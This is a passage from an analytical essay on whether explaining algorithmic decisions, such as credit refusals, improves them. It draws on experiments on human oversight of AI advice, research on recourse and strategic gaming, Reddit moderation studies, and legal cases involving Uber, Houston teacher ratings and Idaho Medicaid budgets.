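People who build and buy models can anticipate having to explain the models' decisions. A developer who knows that every factor may end up in a letter is like a judge who must write reasons before deciding, because both know they must explain while they can still change their minds. The credit developers in O'Shaughnessy's example anticipated the requirement in this way. But none of these studies randomly assigned developers or buyers to explain their choices, so the claim that explaining would improve those choices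 is inferred from people who decide one case at a time. A developer's choice may affect a million applicants and take months of committee meetings.

The evidence applies more directly to staff who decide individual cases. It suggests that the effect of a duty to explain depends on which option requires reasons. The doctors had to justify prescribing and prescribed less, and the police had to justify stops and made fewer. Regulation B requires reasons for refusing credit but not for granting it, so it may make loan officers more likely to approve borderline applicants. If it does, more people like the woman with the leaking roof would get loans, though some would default.

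An organisation may instead require staff to give reasons when they overrule the system. None of these studies tested such a requirement, but the antibiotic and police results suggest that it would reduce overrides and make the remaining ones more accurate. Decisions could still get worse overall.

Suppose a bank's officers overrule the model 100 times a month. Some of these overrides correct a mistake, and others create one. The bank then starts to require a written reason for every override.

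| | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Net mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 100 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Written reason required | 40 | 34 | 6 | 28 |

The bank now avoids 12 fewer mistakes each month, because officers leave more of the model's errors uncorrected. A manager who looked only at overrides would think the policy had worked, because the share that are correct rises from 70 to 85 per cent. With different numbers, the policy could help. In New York, the number of weapons found held steady on the day of the memo, so most of the stops that officers gave up at first seem to have been worthless. The number fell in later years, but Mummolo could not separate the memo's effect from the effects of a new police commissioner and the city's defeat in court.

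A bank can avoid a bias toward accepting the score by requiring the officer to explain her decision whether she agrees with the score or rejects it. This slows each case, and the bank must not accept "I agree with the system" as a reason. Colorado's new law similarly bars human reviewers from simply defaulting to the system's output, but it doesn't require them to write reasons.

### Showing staff why the system gave its advice

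Article 13 depends on a different chain of events. The system gives the loan officer a score with an explanation, she uses the explanation to tell good advice from bad, and follows only the good advice. Researchers have tested parts of this chain many times, usually by having people do a task with and without help from AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of performance. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23), and the gap was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as a loan officer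 does.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference. This surprised them, given how much research had gone into explanations, and they suggested that researchers shift their attention elsewhere. Their result is an average over very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that some explanations help and others do harm. They also compared explained and unexplained advice across experiments that differed in other ways, which is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly gives half of a bank's officers an explanation.

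The results did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI's advice.

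This is discouraging for Article 13. Banks buy scoring models because they expect the models to predict repayment better than staff do. If the banks are right, their officers are in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews, and an explanation has to make up for knowledge the officers lack.

Newer evidence is more favourable to explanations but harder to apply. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

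Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result covers chatbots that explain an answer in words but not the kind of score a bank normally uses. Performance in these experiments could mean speed or creative quality as well as accuracy.

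Another reason such gains may not show better oversight is that an explanation can improve average performance just by making people follow a model's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and an officer who rejects its advice always does the opposite.

| | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Model errors the officer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
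| Without explanation | 70% | 62 | 6 of 20 |
| With persuasive explanation | 90% | 74 | 2 of 20 |

In this example, the explanation adds 12 correct decisions, which would count as a success in a comparison with people working alone. But the officer now catches a third as many of the model's errors, and the bank would have got more decisions right, 80, by using the model without her. If lawmakers want staff to catch mistakes, they need to know how often staff reject bad advice, which an average can hide.

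Walter (2023), in a policy brief on human oversight, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They acknowledge that oversight sometimes works, as when child welfare staff corrected erroneous advice, but conclude that regulators should require evidence that it works in each case.

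### Professionals who could see the discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment much closer to the roof-loan case. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

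The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group decided alone, one had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. To explain the advice, both systems showed a table of each applicant's characteristics with a grade, produced using LIME, beside each one. A professional using the generic AI might see two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female". The researchers also told the group using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

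Despite this plain disclosure, the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led them to discriminate against Italians. They did not always follow either system. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they earned no more than the group without AI.

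Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the discriminatory advice changed decisions and that these reviewers did not filter it out. The experiment can't show what the explanations contributed, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. The professionals might have discriminated even more without the plus and minus signs. But at least in this setting, seeing a forbidden factor in an explanation was not enough to make trained staff discount it.

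The setting may have encouraged the professionals to go along with the system, because they stood to lose money if they picked the weaker applicant. Nobody punished discrimination either, whereas a real bank could face lawsuits for it. But interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest that the problem would persist at work. They saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also said they lacked feedback on whether earlier decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

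An explanation does not give reviewers instructions for acting on it. The table showed a reviewer that the system had marked an applicant down for being a woman, but nobody had told the reviewer what to do about it. A bank could instruct staff to disregard any score in which gender counts, or it could remove gender from the model before staff see the score. The researchers did the latter to build the fair AI, and it shifted decisions without requiring anything from the reviewers. However, it did not reduce bias over nationality, because reviewers still acted partly on their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

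### When the system drafts the reviewer's reasons

Receiving an explanation can also weaken the effect of having to give reasons. Suppose the bank requires its loan officer to write reasons for every decision, and the model supplies a list of the factors behind its score. She can meet the requirement by copying the list into her report, without doing the thinking that might have changed her mind.

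Judges have long been able to leave the writing of their reasons to law clerks. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this with Chinese judges and found that delegating the writing reinforced bias. The experiment didn't involve AI, but a language model costs far less than a clerk and is available to staff who never had clerks.

The bank could try to prevent this by having the officer record a provisional decision and her reasons before it shows her the score. She would then have to form her own view of the applicant, and any later disagreement with the model would help identify the cases that most need a second look. Liu's randomised comparison of judges supports this order, but applying it to lending is an extrapolation. The officer may also defend her first opinion because she has put it in writing, even when the model is right.

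*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes what may be the first systematic use of a language model to write judicial opinions, at a court in Shenzhen. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text into a final judgment. Liu and Li expect this pattern to be typical and stable. The parties may well receive longer and clearer reasons than before, but the judge makes the initial decision before seeing those reasons and leaves the first draft to the model.

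## What people can do with the explanation they receive

A woman who receives a letter refusing her a loan to fix her leaking roof can correct her data, change her behaviour, contest the decision or do nothing. Any of the first three might get her the loan, but they usually don't change the bank's decision rule, so the bank will refuse the next applicant with the same data.

| What she does | Her own outcome | The decision rule for everyone |
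|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The refusal stands | No change |
| Corrects her data | The bank may reverse the refusal | No change, though the bank may find the same error in other files |
| Changes her behaviour | She may get a loan next time | No change at first; it may change if many people do the same and the bank updates its model |
| Contests the decision | The bank may reverse the refusal | Changes only if she shows a fault in the rule and somebody makes the bank fix it |

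### How often people respond

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives two rough figures for how often people use such rights. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets them challenge entries in their credit files. That is about 4 disputes for every 100 of the 200 million people with active credit. In Europe, organisations receive between two and five requests a year for every 1,000 people whose data they hold.

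Stewart cites no source for either figure, and neither is a count of responses to refusals. People dispute credit entries for many reasons, and a European who asks for her data may not want an explanation. The figures also don't include how many disputes led to a correction, or how many corrections changed a decision. A high number of disputes may not mean many corrections. The CFPB has accused the credit bureau Experian of running sham investigations of disputes, in a case that Stewart lists as ongoing.

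Stewart also rated the explanations that organisations gave in 121 legal disputes over algorithms. Organisations named specific factors, with weights or thresholds, in 40 disputes, gave only general categories in 42, and gave no real explanation in 39. People who sue are unusual, so these proportions may not hold for ordinary refusals, but they show that explanations can vary widely even when people care enough to go to court.

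### What an ordinary notice does well

A lender can automatically produce a short list of reasons, at little cost, and send it to every applicant it refuses, including those who would never think to ask for reasons. Applicants can spot mistakes about their own lives without understanding the model. For example, an applicant who has never been bankrupt will know something is wrong if the letter cites a recent bankruptcy.

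Such mistakes are easy to make. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) mentions out-of-date employment records, duplicate entries in credit histories, and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. Often only the applicant would notice them.

But a notice exposes an error only if the error is among the reasons listed and the wording is specific enough. The woman can't tell from "length of employment" that the bank recorded five months in her job instead of five years. She may assume that the bank wants ten years, and give up. Including the figure on file would let her catch the mistake and would cost the bank almost nothing.

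### Five points at which a challenge can fail

If her data are correct and she still thinks the decision was wrong, she has a harder task. Stewart identifies five points at which such a challenge can fail:

1. **Opacity.** She doesn't know why the bank refused her.
2. **Explanation without evidence.** The bank cites her credit history, but she can't check how it assessed that history or how it treated similar applicants.
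3. **Evidence without a forum.** She can show that the bank was wrong, but there is nobody to whom she can appeal.
4. **A forum without standards.** Somebody hears her appeal but has no criteria for deciding it, and can reject it for any reason.
5. **Standards without remedies.** She wins, and nobody corrects the record or the decision.

An explanation requirement addresses opacity. Stewart argues that lawmakers and researchers have focused on opacity and neglected the other problems, above all the lack of evidence.

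Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including jobs, credit, housing, healthcare and policing. Stewart counted claimants as having "access to evidence" if they obtained the system's data, outputs or logic, or could infer a pattern from its results. Claimants counted as successful if they won in court, obtained an injunction or a regulator's finding, or settled for at least $50,000. Forty-eight cases were still pending.

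| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Some or full access | 109 | 101 (93%) |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to whether claimants succeeded. Among claimants with evidence, 34 of the 36 who received a specific explanation succeeded, as did 33 of the 35 who received none. Four claimants had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

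Stewart does not claim that evidence caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants who obtain documents and find nothing wrong may drop their case before it counts as a loss. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong.

The way Stewart classified cases adds to this problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having no access if they could only say that it was biased. Being able to make a specific claim is a sign of a strong case, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from how Stewart defined them.

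Stewart classified all the cases alone. When Stewart reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, 47 received the same rating for access to evidence, which shows that Stewart was consistent but not that anyone else would have agreed. The number of resolved cases without access is also uncertain, since it is 11 in the main results, 13 in another table and 14 in the full list of cases. Three of the losses on that list were claims against Uber and Lyft that failed because of arbitration agreements, so evidence about the algorithm might not have helped.

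In six other cases, courts examined how online platforms' algorithms worked, and the claimants still lost. Stewart attributes the losses to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Even the 93 per cent does not measure how often decision rules changed, because a company that paid $50,000 and kept its system appears in the table as a success for the claimant.

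### Why an explanation may not prove that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by logic instead of counting cases. They distinguish applicants who accept that a refusal was right and need to know what to change, which computer scientists call *recourse*, from those who think it was wrong and need grounds for overturning it. They argue that common explanation methods are much less useful to the second group.

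Suppose the post hoc method LIME shows a rejected loan applicant that asking for a larger loan would raise her chance of approval. This seems absurd to her, so she concludes that the model is faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, she would be right that the model makes a wrong prediction for somebody with data close to hers. The wrong prediction might be for people who ask for $12,000, while the prediction for her $10,000 request is accurate. Most models make some mistakes, so the bank can admit the fault and still stand by its refusal.

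Counterfactual explanations also don't by themselves show that a rejection was wrong. If the bank would have approved an almost identical applicant, the mistake could be the rejection or the approval, and sometimes neither is a mistake. For example, a bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, however similar they are otherwise.

The argument is convincing about her refusal, but a fault in how the model treats cases like hers is a stronger reason to change the decision rule than to reverse her refusal. A regulator who learned that the model favors applicants for asking for more money would want the bank to fix it, whoever first noticed. An explanation too weak to win one applicant her loan could still improve decisions for others, if she can report the fault to someone.

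Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving applicants three other things.

An explanation may show the woman the data the bank used and let her test other values. If she can prove that she has been in her job for five years, and the bank's model approves her with that figure, the bank can defend its refusal only by disputing its own model.

**The decisions of equally good models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that start the process. Other choices would have produced models that predict just as well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank that refused a woman a loan trains ten such models, and seven refuse her while three approve. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least three models are wrong about her. The refusal may still have been right, but her outcome depended partly on chance. The bank could send such cases to a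 loan officer or use the average of all ten models, and either would change how it decides.

**An explanation can give people a chance to submit facts that the model ignores.** A student whose work is flagged as cheating by software can produce her early drafts. A borrower might produce a signed contract for a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that giving the best possible predictor more information never increases its mistakes on average and may reduce them. That result assumes the bank has the extra information about everyone. Applicants will send only what helps them, and the bank would have to allow for that.

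Under Stewart's more detailed proposal for testing, a person who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system and could try up to 50 variations of her data. Stewart's invented example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. Maria chooses what to vary, whereas an employer writing a counterfactual explanation could choose a less embarrassing factor.

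The result would give Maria grounds to appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. It would also be evidence about the decision rule, because other applicants of her age could run the same test. Stewart acknowledges that a company might cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, and suggests unannounced inspections to catch this.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this evidence. They read the right to express one's view as covering new facts, and the right to an explanation as possibly covering tests with other data. The CJEU's 2025 ruling did not go that far, requiring an understandable account of the procedure. Freiesleben and colleagues also concede that banks would have to pay to train extra models and read what applicants send in, and might have to reveal trade secrets. A bank that spends a few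 cents on a letter will resist all this, but it could start with the cheapest item, a copy of the data it used.

### When applicants follow the advice

The woman may instead accept the refusal and try to qualify next time. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) favours counterfactual explanations as a guide to improving, but admits not everyone can act on them. For example, most people can't double the deposit on a house, though doing so is "perhaps a phone call away for some".

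When one applicant follows a bank's advice, her data change but the bank's rule stays the same. When many people follow it, the bank's data change too, and its next model may use a different rule. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines when advice still works after many people have followed it. The answer depends on whether following the advice changes the outcome being predicted (*improvement*) or only the prediction (*gaming*).

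Their example is a company that uses a model to choose software engineers to interview. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or to be very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Studying for the degree teaches people software engineering. GitHub activity is only a sign that someone already knows it, and anyone can inflate that activity with a tool that posts updates every day.

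Suppose 100 applicants without a degree are active on GitHub, and 80 of them are good engineers. The company interviews anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. It advises rejected applicants to be more active, and 300 of them become active by installing the tool. Only 30 of those 300 are good engineers. When the company updates its model, 110 of the 400 active applicants are good, or 27.5 per cent, so it stops interviewing them.

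The advice has now failed the people who followed it and harmed the original 80, who were good engineers all along and did nothing differently. In this case, explanations changed the decision rule for everyone in a way no lawmaker intended.

König and colleagues conclude that standard counterfactual explanations are risky because they give the smallest change that flips the prediction, whether or not it makes the person more suitable. In their tests, advice aimed at real improvement stayed valid in a wide range of settings. For the woman with the leaking roof, paying off $3,000 is an improvement if lower debts make her more likely to repay the new loan. She would be gaming the system if she moved the debt to a lender that the bank can't see.

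### Would a known rule stop working?

Companies often say they keep their systems secret in part to stop people from gaming them. FICO, which produces the best-known American credit score, keeps its exact formula secret partly to make the score harder to manipulate.

The worry has some experimental support. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders judge borrowers by how they use their phones. An app recorded participants' phone use and paid them if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When the researchers disclosed how the app made its guesses, standard models' predictive performance fell by an average of 23 per cent.

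The researchers then built a decision rule on the assumption that people would cheat. They had already paid participants to change particular habits, so they knew which were easy to fake. For instance, people could easily send more texts but had less control over how many messages they received. The new rule relied less on habits that were easy to fake, and disclosing it reduced performance by only about 8 per cent.

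A lender that has to reveal its rule therefore has a reason to choose a different one, even if no applicant objects to the old one and no court forbids it. The experiment offered small rewards instead of loans, and the researchers revealed far more than a refusal letter does, so an ordinary notice would probably give a lender much less reason to change its rule. Participants also had nothing to gain in the experiment from actually becoming richer or more intelligent, while borrowers sometimes do have an incentive to improve their finances. In a survey that Björkegren and colleagues cite, qualifying for larger loans was one of the main reasons people in Kenya and Tanzania gave for saving in digital accounts, and people with savings may well be safer borrowers.

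Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, argue that a firm can gain from publishing its decision rule even if everyone games it. In their model, a firm wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent. Instead it looks at education, which makes anyone more productive and which talented people acquire more easily, and at a trait that is more common among talented people, such as wearing glasses. The trait doesn't affect productivity and takes almost no effort to fake, but applicants don't know that the firm uses it unless the firm tells them.

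This example uses invented numbers that fit the model. Of 100 applicants, 50 are talented. Forty of the talented applicants and 10 of the others wear glasses. The job pays $60,000. A talented worker is worth $100,000 to the firm, and an untalented one is worth nothing. A training course adds $20,000 to either worker's value. The course costs talented people $40,000 in money and effort, and costs the others $65,000.

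While the rule is secret, the firm hires the 50 people with glasses. Talented applicants have an 80 per cent chance of a job without taking the course, so they don't take it. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses, so glasses no longer indicate talent. An applicant picked at random is worth only $50,000 to the firm, less than the salary, so the firm hires only people who have taken the course. The talented applicants then take it, but the others don't, because it would cost them more than the job pays.

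| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | 40 talented, 10 others | 50 talented |
| Firm's profit | $1 million | $3 million |
| Average gain for a talented applicant | $48,000 | $20,000 |
| Average gain for any other applicant | $12,000 | $0 |

The firm's profit triples. Half of the increase comes from better selection and half from the course itself. Once gaming destroys the worthless signal, talented people have to distinguish themselves by doing something useful.

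However, both groups of applicants are worse off. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish its rule, applicants would prefer it to stay secret. The firm and applicants can both gain if the course is moderately expensive, both groups take it, and it raises productivity enough. A law meant to help applicants by forcing firms to publish their rules could therefore harm them, even if it made hiring more accurate.

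The model shows that gaming need not ruin a published rule, but it doesn't show that publication usually helps. The result depends on the firm being able to rely instead on something useful that talented people can acquire more easily than others. In lending, the people who can most easily reduce their debts may be those with rich relatives. The model also requires the firm to publish its entire rule. A letter that lists "length of employment" as a reason gives an applicant much less information to use for either gaming the rule or improving.

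### Explanations that changed users on Reddit

Much more evidence on how people respond to explanations comes from Reddit, a discussion website made up of thousands of communities, each with its own rules. Volunteer moderators and automated programs remove posts that break the rules, sometimes without an explanation.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million posts. It found that when users received an explanation for a removal, moderators were less likely to remove their later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Many of the explanations taught users what the community expected.

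The researchers did not randomly assign explanations. Moderators may make more effort with people who seem likely to learn, and these people might have improved anyway. The analysis also can't easily distinguish users who accepted the rules from users who learned to evade them. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) points out this uncertainty in research of this kind.

A newer study gives some reason to think that the improvement is real. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, who followed about 10,000 Reddit users. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules, and their later posts received more upvotes (readers' votes of approval). Both effects were stronger when users had received an explanation or guidelines. Users who had only learned to evade moderators would have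 no obvious reason to receive more upvotes. But this study, too, reports associations, and users may improve because they gain experience.

Zhou and colleagues examined 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. Longer explanations were associated with less repeated rule-breaking after routine violations, but could have the opposite effect after serious ones. Users were also more likely to keep posting within the rules after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator or a moderation team.

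Explanations can also affect whether people accept a decision. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18 per cent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 per cent did not understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. A community could therefore reduce complaints about a bad rule by explaining it well.

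None of these effects requires a moderator to change a rule. Suppose a community removes every post without a question mark in the title, and explanations reduce the share of these posts from 10 per cent to 6. The removal rate falls by 40 per cent, although the rule is the same. Similarly, if a bank refused fewer people after it began to explain its decisions, researchers would have to run the old applications through the new system to find out whether the bank had changed its rule or the applicants had changed their data.

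## When courts and regulators demand an explanation

An applicant who finds a fault in a bank's decision rule can usually win only her own loan. A court or regulator can make the bank change the rule, and can demand documents that the bank would never send to an applicant. But even when a system has changed, the explanation may not be the cause. The organisation may have changed the system before the demand, or a substantive legal rule may have required the change anyway.

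### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the way it blocked drivers from its app. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the low ratings persisted. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

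The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions of a kind that Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits, and had not told drivers as much about them as Article 13 requires. The Board gives a single amount for both violations. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, confirms that the published summary doesn't divide the fine, so we can't tell from it how much was for the failure to inform drivers.

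CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, says that the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. That is about an eightieth of the new fine, but the earlier case also concerned drivers' access to their data, so the difference between the two fines does not show how much of the new one was for the automated decisions.

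The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, and the Board says Uber has stopped them but doesn't say when. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber says the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". If so, the fine came too late to cause the change. The investigation may still have contributed, since CNIL received a complaint backed by 171 French drivers in 2020.

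In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided two cases about Uber, one of them on deactivations, and a third about Ola, a similar app. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report that the court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

Uber has appealed the fine and disputes some of the facts. It says it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber told reporters that its policies now include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions.

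Adding a human reviewer changes the decision rule even if the software still flags the same drivers. The number of drivers who keep their accounts as a result depends on how often reviewers disagree with the software. None of the published reports includes that figure or shows whether Uber changed what counts as suspected fraud.

The ban on automated decisions probably mattered more here than the duty to explain them. If Uber had given every driver a perfect explanation but kept deactivating accounts automatically, it would still have violated Article 22 unless an exception applied. If people had meaningfully reviewed the deactivations, Article 22 would no longer have applied, and the special duty to explain automated decisions probably would not have applied either.

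Drivers' rights to information did help start the case. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss digital rights group, helped drivers request data about the algorithmic decisions affecting their work, and Sterling reports that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation. In *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority*, PersonalData.IO (2026) says its research revealed that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or any chance to appeal. The group is preparing a class action against Uber, so it has an interest in that account, but the regulator reached a similar conclusion.

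### Houston's secret teacher scores

Starting in the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how a software company, SAS, calculated the scores. SAS compared the growth of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 received the worst of five ratings.

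Suppose a teacher's students fall 3.3 points short of average growth. If the standard error is 1.5, her index is −2.2 and she gets the worst rating, but if it is 1.7, her index is −1.9 and she gets the second worst. To check her rating, she would need to know how SAS calculated both the shortfall and the standard error.

The district aimed for at least 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, but only 20 to 25 per cent did in each of the three years to 2014. Nine teachers and their union sued, arguing that the constitution entitled them to see the data and algorithms behind a score that could lead to their dismissal.

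SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it would not promptly correct a known mistake. Changing one teacher's information meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could alter every other teacher's report.

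In May 2017 the court let the teachers' procedural claim go ahead. A public employer must give a teacher its reasons for dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error, and these teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The court rejected all their other claims. It accepted that the scores might be a poor measure of teaching, but held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

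This is unusually good evidence that a duty to explain can by itself exclude a decision rule, which is route (a). The judge objected to rating teachers by a measure they couldn't check, but found nothing unlawful in using a crude one. SAS didn't have to reveal its trade secrets, because the proper remedy was to end the policy. So the lawsuit never established whether the scores were correct.

The case ended in a settlement in which the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher as long as she could not independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, AFT. The local union's president said this ended the practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet that condition. Under these terms, the district could return to the same crude measure if a vendor opened its method to inspection.

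The district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016, two years into the lawsuit and before the ruling. The lawsuit may have been the reason, or something else, such as cost. The district told the court that it was considering similar models, including SAS's, so the settlement's clearest effect was to stop it from returning to secret scores.

The teachers could rely on the constitution because they worked for a public body and had contracts that gave them a protected interest in their jobs. The woman with the leaking roof has no constitutional claim against a private bank.

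### Idaho's disability budgets

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for care that lets disabled adults in Idaho live at home. In 2011 the state cut some of their budgets. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them, says in its account *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula.

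The formula turned out to be as simple as a lender's points table. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman whose calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94. Adjustments for her other needs produced the final budget.

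The state's notices included a copy of this calculation, but the court still rejected them. The model was readable, but someone whose budget had fallen needed to know what had changed since the year before, and a list of this year's additions and subtractions didn't show that.

Because of this failure, the court barred Idaho from reducing the budgets until the state sent adequate notices and made its documents available. It also restored the budgets of the people who had sued to their pre-July 2011 levels, although no court had yet decided whether the formula was sound. The court later extended this protection to everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on the notice in 2015.

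Investigating the formula then exposed faults that nobody could have seen by reading it:

- Idaho had started with the records of 3,512 people but could use only 733 to build the tool. The court says that errors and missing data eliminated 66 per cent of the sample, but these two figures imply 79 per cent.
- One region was substantially underrepresented.
- The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little.
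- When staff had reconsidered budgets by hand, a step the state later abolished, they had raised 62 per cent of them.
- Idaho knew that it should recalibrate the tool every year, but had not done so.

In 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and ordered the state to work with their lawyers on a plan to improve and test it. The ban on arbitrary decisions, a substantive rule, required the new formula, and the disclosure supplied the evidence. The judge called understanding the tool "crucial" to the winning arguments and awarded the lawyers $400,234 in fees for four years of work. Few applicants could pay for such an investigation to find out the reasons for the decision in their letter.

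The appeal process was also flawed. Managers could raise a budget only to protect someone's "health and safety", which no written rule defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. The state barred people from using a scoring booklet at hearings, even though a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help, and that most could not read the notice. Because an explanation would be of little use to someone who had to appeal alone, the court required the state to find each person a suitable representative.

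The new formula has been delayed. In *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, a 2021 order, the same court recounts that Idaho agreed in a settlement to develop a new tool, with the goal of finishing in two years, and to keep benefits at their earlier, higher level until it was ready. The court approved the settlement in January 2017. When the state missed the target, the court set a deadline of June 2022. According to a document from the Idaho Legislature (2026), the state was on course to meet that deadline until lawyers for the disabled adults raised new concerns that spring.

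Idaho later faced another dispute over secrecy when it chose a new assessment whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a federal magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic". The state had to allow access or choose another assessment. In *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the group says the court refused the state's request to reconsider.

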